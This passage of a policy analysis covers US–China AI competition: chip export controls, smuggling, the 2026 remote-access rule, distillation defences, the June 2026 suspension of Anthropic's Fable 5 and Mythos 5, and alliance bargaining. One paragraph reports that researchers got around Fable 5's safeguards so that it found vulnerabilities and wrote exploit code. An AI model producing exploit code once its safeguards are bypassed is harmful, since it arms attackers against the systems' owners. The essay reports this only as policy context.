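Feith, who supports export controls, estimates in a Hudson Institute analysis that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. He thinks the difference could grow to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

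A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and engineering, so the number of chips matters too. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei is likely to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as its American competition. If that percentage doubled every year, Huawei would take about six years to catch up.

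Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes more progress than Feith does. It finds that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures of processing and data transfer. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia when the paper was written. Manufacturing is one of the main obstacles, because American controls on chipmaking machinery make large-scale production more expensive.

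The machinery controls have slowed China without stopping it. They were meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips finer than 14 or 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. This shows that it is risky to treat a technical threshold as a permanent barrier, though making a phone chip doesn't prove that SMIC can produce millions of large AI processors cheaply.

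Software is the other obstacle. DeepSeek is adapting its programs from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative. The first company to do this has to do much of the work, which others can then reuse. American controls may therefore be helping Huawei attract software developers, which would have been harder while Nvidia's chips were freely available. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has similarly warned that excluding American chipmakers could benefit their Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain from selling to China, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

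### Smuggled chips

Through smuggling, China can get the best American chips without waiting for its own factories to improve. Since 2024 American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). The investigation doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and there is no reliable public count of how many chips reach China illegally.

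According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese open models that suggested training on Blackwell chips. If the method is sound, companies that publish their weights will find it hard to hide their use of banned hardware. But the patterns can't show where the chips were. A company could have used smuggled chips in Shenzhen or rented ones in Malaysia.

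The main countermeasures are checks on buyers and licences for destinations where diversion is likely. The November 2026 rule introduced such licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts shipments to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier reports them monthly. These measures make bulk purchases by shell companies riskier. They do less about chips already abroad, most of which researchers have not traced to a specific building.

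### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent time on them legally in another country, so there was less reason to smuggle them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

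The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its main innovation is an end-use control, which bases the licence requirement on what the buyer will do with the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

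A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold therefore comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed it.

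At the processor speed assumed earlier for hidden data centres, 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, 25 times larger, would take more than eight years. The threshold therefore allows the training of modest models but not frontier ones.

Dividing the work among many small data centres wouldn't necessarily avoid the rule. Centres count together if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. A group of Chinese companies might rent 700 chips at each of ten sites to serve their customers, but to train one large model across all ten, they would have to link the sites, which would put them over the threshold.

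Exporters must now also obtain the data centre's records of its checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by using a middleman. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if somebody else uses the compute to train or supply models for a restricted company. A data centre that later starts serving such companies also needs a licence, even if it didn't import the chips. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

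The control has two notable gaps. It exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because installing a chip there isn't an export. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore still rent from an American data centre, though American authorities could monitor that site much more easily than one abroad.

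The most contentious part of the rule is how it interprets an earlier ban. In October 2023 the Bureau banned the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. It now says that this already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the only remote user or remotely used more than half the compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's statements about earlier deployments "contestable".

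The Bureau's history makes its reading harder to defend. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over this kind of access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

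The Bureau's argument is stronger for new shipments. The chips are American technology, and export rules have long taken account of how a buyer will use controlled goods. The rule treats a later change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer, which needs its own licence. That is harder to defend for a data centre that has owned its chips for years and hasn't moved them. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. A court could probably uphold the controls on new exports while rejecting some of the duties on existing data centres.

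Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. But companies postpone models for many reasons, and a few weeks of spare capacity might only mean that customers were waiting for lawyers or licences. Chinese companies could also move some of this work to Huawei's chips or to H200s they already own.

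### Distillation

Chinese companies can also save compute by using American models to train their own. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many ways to reach a goal and learns from the results. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts that share at a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese developer can collect the successful answers and train its model on them without running all the failed attempts.

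DeepSeek demonstrated distillation by training one of its small models on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Matching a frontier model across many subjects takes far more data. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

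American companies have responded by hiding more of their models' reasoning and looking harder for suspicious customers. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, which makes failed attempts expensive. It estimates that these measures have reduced the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but says they may not stay effective.

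Cutting 180 million messages by 99 per cent would still leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. If a model can learn most of what it can from a few good examples, the remaining messages could still be valuable. But each message would be less useful without the reasoning, and the abilities that are easiest to copy may not be the ones that matter most at the frontier.

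In its policy essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls American chip controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so tighter rules would probably help its business. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

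The ChinaTalk article compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The developers distil American models, but they also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy similar training material more cheaply. Defences against distillation would leave the other two advantages in place. Following is much less useful to a company that wants to overtake, because once it catches up, it has nobody to copy.

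Imitation changes the usual argument about slowing down. Suppose imitation is worth six months to Chinese developers. If American companies hold each model back for six months longer, Chinese developers also wait six months longer for new models to copy, so the American lead might barely shrink. This reasoning is weaker if the delay also slows American research, or if Chinese companies can steal the unreleased models. It also depends on the six-month estimate, which is in doubt because the compute ratio is uncertain.

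### Published research and talent

Export controls can't stop a Chinese engineer from reading an American paper. Researchers also learn from blog posts, conferences and conversations with former colleagues, and open-weight models spread techniques as well as finished systems. Companies can respond by publishing less, as they already do to some extent when they hide a model's reasoning. But secrecy also keeps useful ideas from other companies in the same bloc, and it may slow the safety research that the bloc's lead is supposed to allow time for.

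A small clue can save a rival a lot of compute. If a developer would otherwise have to test ten expensive methods to find one that works, learning which one an American company chose could spare it most of the failed experiments. It could learn this from a short conversation, without obtaining any code or weights. There is no good estimate of how many months such knowledge saves, so some of the progress people attribute to distillation may come from these clues instead.

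Keeping talent from rivals is even harder. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them are staying there to work. The American-led bloc could try to recruit them, and its companies have more money to do so. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the bloc instead rejected researchers because of their nationality, it would lose people it needs and probably send some of them to its rivals.

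Skilled researchers can also get more from each chip, as DeepSeek did. But they need chips to test their ideas, so talent and compute are only partly interchangeable. China's shortage of compute may push its researchers to look for efficient methods, while American researchers, who have more chips, can try more ideas. Once Chinese companies publish an efficient method, American companies can use it too, on far more chips.

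### Measurements that would settle the question

The new rule and the stronger defences against distillation both date from the second half of 2026. Models released soon afterwards may have finished most of their training before then, so the first fair test will be the models that Chinese companies train in 2027. The table shows which results would support each view.

| Measurement | Exclusion is working | Exclusion is failing |
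|---|---|---|
| Gap on private tests at the end of 2027 | More than ten months and growing | Six months or less |
| Chinese models trained entirely on Huawei chips | Well behind those trained on Nvidia's | As good as those trained on Nvidia's |
| Huawei's output compared with American output | Still around 1 to 2 per cent | Doubling every year |
| Traces of banned chips in newly trained Chinese models | Rare | Common |

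American officials and companies tightened both measures at about the same time, so if the gap widened, comparing Chinese developers would help show which measure had caused it. If those that had rented compute abroad fell behind while those with their own chips kept up, the rule would be the likely cause. If all of them fell behind, mainly in skills that American models acquire through reinforcement learning, such as mathematics and programming, the defences against distillation would be a better explanation.

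The size of a bloc's advantage also depends on the speed of progress. At 13-fold growth a year, a six-month lead amounts to about 3.6 times as much effective compute. If AI began to automate its own development and growth rose to 50-fold, the same lead would amount to about seven times as much, so the bloc could pull further ahead in ability while still leading by only six months. Researchers should therefore report what each side's models can do as well as how many months separate them.

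American officials would also have to decide how large a lead they need. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington this question, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The present lead could cover three months of extra testing for each model. Even if Chinese companies stopped following it closely, the United States might have a lead of 13 or 14 months, and a year's pause in development would use up nearly all of that.

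## Do members stay when access is used as leverage?

To stay ahead of China, the United States needs partners that follow its rules, and its main leverage over them is its power to withhold chips and models. If it never uses that power, partners may stop believing that it will. But using it gives them a reason to become less dependent on the United States, and the less dependent they are, the less they have to fear from the next threat.

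A simple condition captures the dilemma. Suppose the bloc leader makes a demand that would cost a member *d* to obey. Let *q* be the chance that the member loses access if it refuses, *r* the chance that it loses access even if it obeys, and *L* the damage from a cut-off. The member should obey if:

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *d*

The table uses invented numbers. A member loses 20 by obeying, and obedient members are safe (*r* = 0). A member that is cut off loses 80 if it has no fallback and 30 if it has one. Each cell gives the expected loss from refusing.

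| | 20% chance of punishment | 50% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 16: refuse | 40: obey |
| Fallback ready | 6: refuse | 15: refuse |

If the leader carries out a threat, members become more likely to expect punishment, and those without a fallback start to obey. Over the following years they build fallbacks, and then even the more credible threat fails. Stanford FSI makes a similar point about smaller countries, which may be able to use their leverage over AI suppliers only once before the suppliers diversify.

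By the same condition, obeying isn't worthwhile if it gives a member too little protection. If *q* is 50 per cent but *r* is 30 per cent, refusing adds only 16 to the expected loss of a member without a fallback, which is less than the 20 it loses by obeying. Cut-offs that hit loyal members too, as the American one did in June 2026, therefore encourage every member to insure against losing access rather than obey.

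### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by News Times (2026), that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic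 could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But if its tests were sound, the order protected nobody from this technique, and allied users could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

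Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets its Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

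Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and its published advice was that remote use of software is not an export. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order before the end of the month, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

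The order's scope mattered most to the alliance. Letters of this type usually concern trade with particular customers, and Just Security calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The order treated a British hospital the same as a Russian spy agency. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). In a review, the State Department might have pointed out that it was about to welcome 11 new signatories to Pax Silica.

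### Americans first

On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for listed organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

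Under the order, Americans and foreigners lost Fable 5 for the same period of about 18 days. But American organisations got earlier access to Mythos 5, which is better suited to finding weaknesses in computer systems.

After the episode, Anthropic promised the American government more access before release. When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials will be able to test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff. Fried says the executive order of 2 June makes early access compulsory, whereas Mayer Brown says it is voluntary. The difference may matter little in practice, because every developer has now seen what can happen if officials are unhappy after a launch. OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

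An ally can lose access to a model even after helping to test it. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost access.

Testing before release delays everyone equally, but a staged release mainly harms those who don't get access first. The best Chinese models are probably six to ten months behind the American frontier, so a new American model offers abilities unavailable elsewhere for about that long. A foreign company that receives it two months late loses between a fifth and a third of that period. The delay matters most for the security work that concerns Leicht, especially if attackers get a comparable model in the meantime.

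### What allies asked for

The order came days before a G7 summit in France, and Western allies arrived unsettled, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. France's minister for Europe, Benjamin Haddad, wrote that Europe could not remain an open market dependent on technology that others control. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects these reactions and one from the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders, who called for faster development of Dutch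 models but also wanted Fable 5 back.

European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade.

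In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Center for European Policy Analysis), Reiners (2026) argues that these fears were overblown. He thinks officials reacted hastily to a security report with the only tool they had, and that they could coerce allies without ordering America's most profitable companies to stop selling. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital loses the model either way. An accidental cut-off is also harder for allies to avoid than a punishment, because they can't prevent it by making concessions.

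Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital official, went to Washington in June to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal assurance. France had earlier obtained an informal assurance that coalition members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, a technology Europe controls.

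Reiners wants the United States to guarantee access, and the administration has already applied the same logic to China. It relaxed its controls on Nvidia's chips partly because it feared that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei. An ally that cannot rely on American models has a similar reason to look for another supplier.

### The August letter

In August 2026, Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, who include the full signatories of Pax Silica. Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to the Reuters report, which The Indian Express carried as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not mention China,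 but an American official confirmed that it was meant to stop countries from joining both sides.

No one has publicly confirmed that the department sent the letter. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Its public position is slightly looser than the draft, since it rules out only a "substantive" part in rival initiatives. A country that joined WAICO but did little there could argue that it had complied.

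In practice, the demand applied to Kazakhstan alone, the only known member of both groups. The threat behind it was also weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities. Kazakhstan would lose that access if expelled, but its Nvidia chips depend on separate export licences. *L* in the condition above is therefore small unless the United States links those licences to membership.

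Expelling Kazakhstan would also cost the United States a partner with large reserves of critical minerals, and one purpose of the letter was to keep such resources from China. Publicity may have been more useful than enforcement. Every signatory learned that American officials disliked membership of both organisations, and the department did not have to decide what to do about Kazakhstan, the only country that belonged to both. Kazakhstan has not announced that it is leaving either one. No other Pax Silica signatory is known to have joined WAICO since the leak. The warning may have deterred them, or few of them may have wanted to join.

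### New licences for loyal members

The November 2026 chip rule tested the alliance in a different way. American officials released it on the day that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two of the partners it affects, signed the San Francisco Declaration (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, yet the rule imposes new licence requirements on it alongside Indonesia and Brazil, which helped to found WAICO. The rule exempts American-owned data centres, so the burden falls mainly on their local and other foreign competitors. The UAE also faces extra licence requirements, despite its 2025 agreement with the United States.

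American officials can reasonably defend the licence requirement, because a friendly government may not know which Chinese companies rent computing power on its territory. Companies can also still get access if their applications are approved. If the Bureau approves most applications within a few weeks, members will lose little and may gain clearer rules, but if approval takes a year, companies will start to build elsewhere. Approval times for Singapore and the UAE would therefore be a better sign of the alliance's strength than the fact that both countries have signed.

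The signatures are weak evidence because signing committed governments to little. Even the five proposed working groups had no announced members or meeting dates, according to VOA's *미한 등 10개국, ‘AI 공급망 보호’ 선언…5개 분야 실무그룹 추진*. A government that trusted the United States would have signed, and so would one that resented the rule but was about to apply for licences under it. The signatories also had no time to react to the rule unless American officials had warned them about it.

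### Words and behaviour since June

If allied governments had acted on what they said in June, the effects should have appeared in membership, sales, contracts and budgets. Pax Silica's membership instead grew from 14 signatories when the order arrived to 26 by the end of July, counting the European Union. Eleven of the 12 newcomers signed between 23 and 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off. Most had probably begun negotiating earlier, and little was at stake. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that the State Department announced a $250 million fund for the initiative. Divided equally among the other 25 signatories, that would be $10 million each.

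Anthropic's sales also kept growing, though more slowly. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Quarterly growth therefore fell from almost 150 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third.

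The timing doesn't fit a direct effect of the cut-off on growth, since nearly all the days without Fable 5 fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest. Customers might have lost trust and spent less afterwards, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI, disappointing Anthropic models and customers' dislike of the company's rules on keeping their data. The totals also combine American and foreign customers, so we can't tell from them whether foreign customers in particular spent less. Anthropic warned investors that similar government actions could recur and damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but a prospectus has to list such risks whether or not they have begun to occur.

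There is less evidence about contracts. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites France's Thales and Spain's Telefónica, which both signed agreements with Google Cloud in May. The deals came before the order, so they show how dependent European companies already were rather than how they responded to it. Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research told Raconteur that most European businesses worry about sovereignty more than they did, but still put adopting AI and raising productivity ahead of full sovereignty.

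European spending doesn't yet provide evidence of a response either. The Commission's sovereignty package predates the order. The French developer Mistral was already in talks to raise €3 billion when the order came, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико: Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico report. Members of the European Parliament presented draft amendments in November, after the order, but these are not law and commit no money. Stanford FSI finds that many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. So far the order has changed allied politicians' rhetoric much more than the known actions of their governments and companies.

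### Loyal or captive?

Members may have stayed because they still value the alliance and see June as a mistake that the United States quickly corrected, or because they would like to leave but have nowhere equally good to go. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the data centres and power to support new competitors.

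*Fable in Shackles*, an essay for investors written while the models were off, predicts that strategic customers will pay for local backups even if they are worse. A reader replied that companies outside the United States and China lack the money to compete at the frontier, and that Chinese companies can't buy the large linked chip systems that the biggest models need. The reader put Chinese models at about one trillion parameters, but Moonshot and Alibaba have since reached about two trillion. The hardware limit is therefore less rigid than the reader suggested, though Chinese models remain months behind.

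Viola's trip to Washington supports the second explanation, since a government with a good alternative would probably not have signed after the United States refused its main request. But five months is a short time to judge from. A ministry can budget for a fallback within a year but needs longer to build one, so even a country that decided in June to reduce its dependence might have little to show by November.

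The two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that already have equally good alternatives. Open models can summarise documents about as well as the newest American ones, so a customer who feared another cut-off could easily move that work. Prices and new releases would also cause some switching, but among American customers too. Suppose that in the year after June, foreign customers moved 30 per cent of their routine work to models on their own servers, and American customers moved 10 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points would be a rough measure of foreigners' fear of the American government, though probably an underestimate, because Americans also lost Fable 5 and some may have bought backups too.

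New contracts would also show how much members worry about losing access. Foreign customers that stay but insist on shorter terms, notice before a suspension or the right to run a copy locally want protection against their supplier's government, while those that renew for five years on the old terms are not very worried. The clearest test would come if a Chinese or European model matched the best American models and members could choose freely. If they had stayed only because they had no alternative, the United States would lose its partners at about the same time as its lead.

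## Does mutual dependence restrain the blocs or arm them?

The two blocs also depend on each other. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, and American factories need minerals that China refines. If a war would cut both sides off from these supplies, peace may be safer while the two AI stacks remain linked. But each side can also exploit the other's needs, and a country that fears losing a vital supply may fight to secure it, in which case peace may be safer once the stacks are separate.

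### Three theories of interdependence

Liberal theorists argue that trade discourages war because fighting usually stops commerce between the two sides, so the more valuable their trade, the more they lose by going to war. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, applied this idea to computer networks and called it "entanglement". A state whose systems are tied to its rival's is less likely to attack them, because the attack could damage its own. Realists argue that trade can make war more likely. As the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* explains, they see interdependence as a vulnerability, which a state may try to escape by seizing the resources it needs.

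*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) focuses more on the shape of a network than on the amount of trade. Global networks tend to form around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub may be able to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see every cell. It may also be able to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

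A government also needs institutions at home that can give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies, when they agreed to, could both monitor users of the main messaging system for banks and cut them off. On the internet, the American government could collect information, but it had no institution that could force other states off the network. It can do both with AI chips, because the November 2026 rule on remote access lets officials refuse licences and requires exporters to collect records about data centres' customers. The June order against Anthropic's models suggests that the government has a similar power over models, though on weaker legal ground.

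The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about current trade than about the trade they expect in future. A state that expects good access to markets and supplies has a reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose that access may go to war while trade is still flowing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 10 a year from an imported supply and looks ten years ahead. Seizing the source would be worth 50 after the costs of war. If the country expects the trade to last, peace is worth 100. If it expects to be cut off after three years, peace is worth 30 and it does better to fight, even though its trade today is the same in both cases.

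A domestic substitute can remove this motive. If the country could produce its own supply, worth 6 a year, as soon as the cut-off came, peace would be worth 72 (30 + 7 × 6). But if its factories were not ready until the eighth year, peace would be worth 48 (30 + 3 × 6), slightly less than war. Separation can therefore be dangerous while it is under way, even if it would make both sides safer once complete.

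### Japan and the oil embargo

The standard example of Copeland's theory is Japan in 1941. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japanese assets and the oil shipments stopped. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, summarises Copeland as arguing that Japan had tried hard to make peace with the United States until the embargo pushed its leaders into a desperate war for survival.

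Historians dispute whether the American government intended a complete embargo. Some think President Roosevelt wanted to keep selling limited amounts of oil, and that officials turned the freeze into a total ban. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that began soon after the First World War. If the first group is right, chip licences carry a similar risk, because a president may intend a limited restriction while the officials who process applications impose a much tighter one.

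In a review of Copeland's book, Benjamin Fordham doubts that domestic politics mattered as little as Copeland claims (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, 2016). Assassinations and other pressures had helped leave Japan with uncompromising leaders, who chose a war that many of them expected to lose. Different leaders facing the same embargo might have given way.

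Fordham also criticises how Copeland chose his evidence. Copeland studied 40 periods between 1790 and 1991, and Responsible Statecraft reports that interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them. But Copeland chose wars, crises and the years leading up to them, which leaves out countries that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. His cases therefore can't show how often a state fears a cut-off but doesn't fight.

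*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that Germany and Japan went to war while weak but rising, although standard models predict that a rising state will wait. One explanation, from Copeland's theory, is that waiting helps only a state that expects to keep rising. China is also rising, but it has more reason to wait than Japan had. Its own chip industry is growing, and a chip embargo works more slowly than an oil embargo because chips aren't used up like fuel.

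### Rare earths for chips

In the trade conflict of 2025 and 2026, each side held a chokepoint. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

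China had already used this position in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced global tariffs, China began requiring exporters to get approval for every shipment of seven rare earths. NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* reports that magnet shortages threatened car and robot production worldwide and effectively gave China an advantage in trade talks.

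In late September 2025 the American government published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In October China announced much wider controls. They covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A $30,000 AI processor would have been covered if it contained just $30 worth of Chinese rare earths. In response, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China.

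Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth restrictions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China paused the October controls and the 2024 ban but kept the April controls, which Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) interprets as a sign that China wanted to keep a valuable bargaining chip. China also kept its ban on exports to the American military, according to JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*.

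The two governments soon described the deal differently. The White House said China had promised general licences, which can cover repeated shipments for up to three years, but two weeks after the summit China had not commented on that promise. The White House published a new statement on rare earths in May 2026, and Henry Sanderson of RUSI told S&P Global (2026) that its wording suggested China would keep its licensing system. In early November 2026 Bessent was still urging China to "fully and immediately" carry out its Busan commitments.

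That month both governments extended their pauses, but only until 10 January 2027. Days later the United States released its rule on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November the ministry extended the pause on its 2024 ban until 27 January. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China. On 1 December the ministry complained about the chip rule again, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

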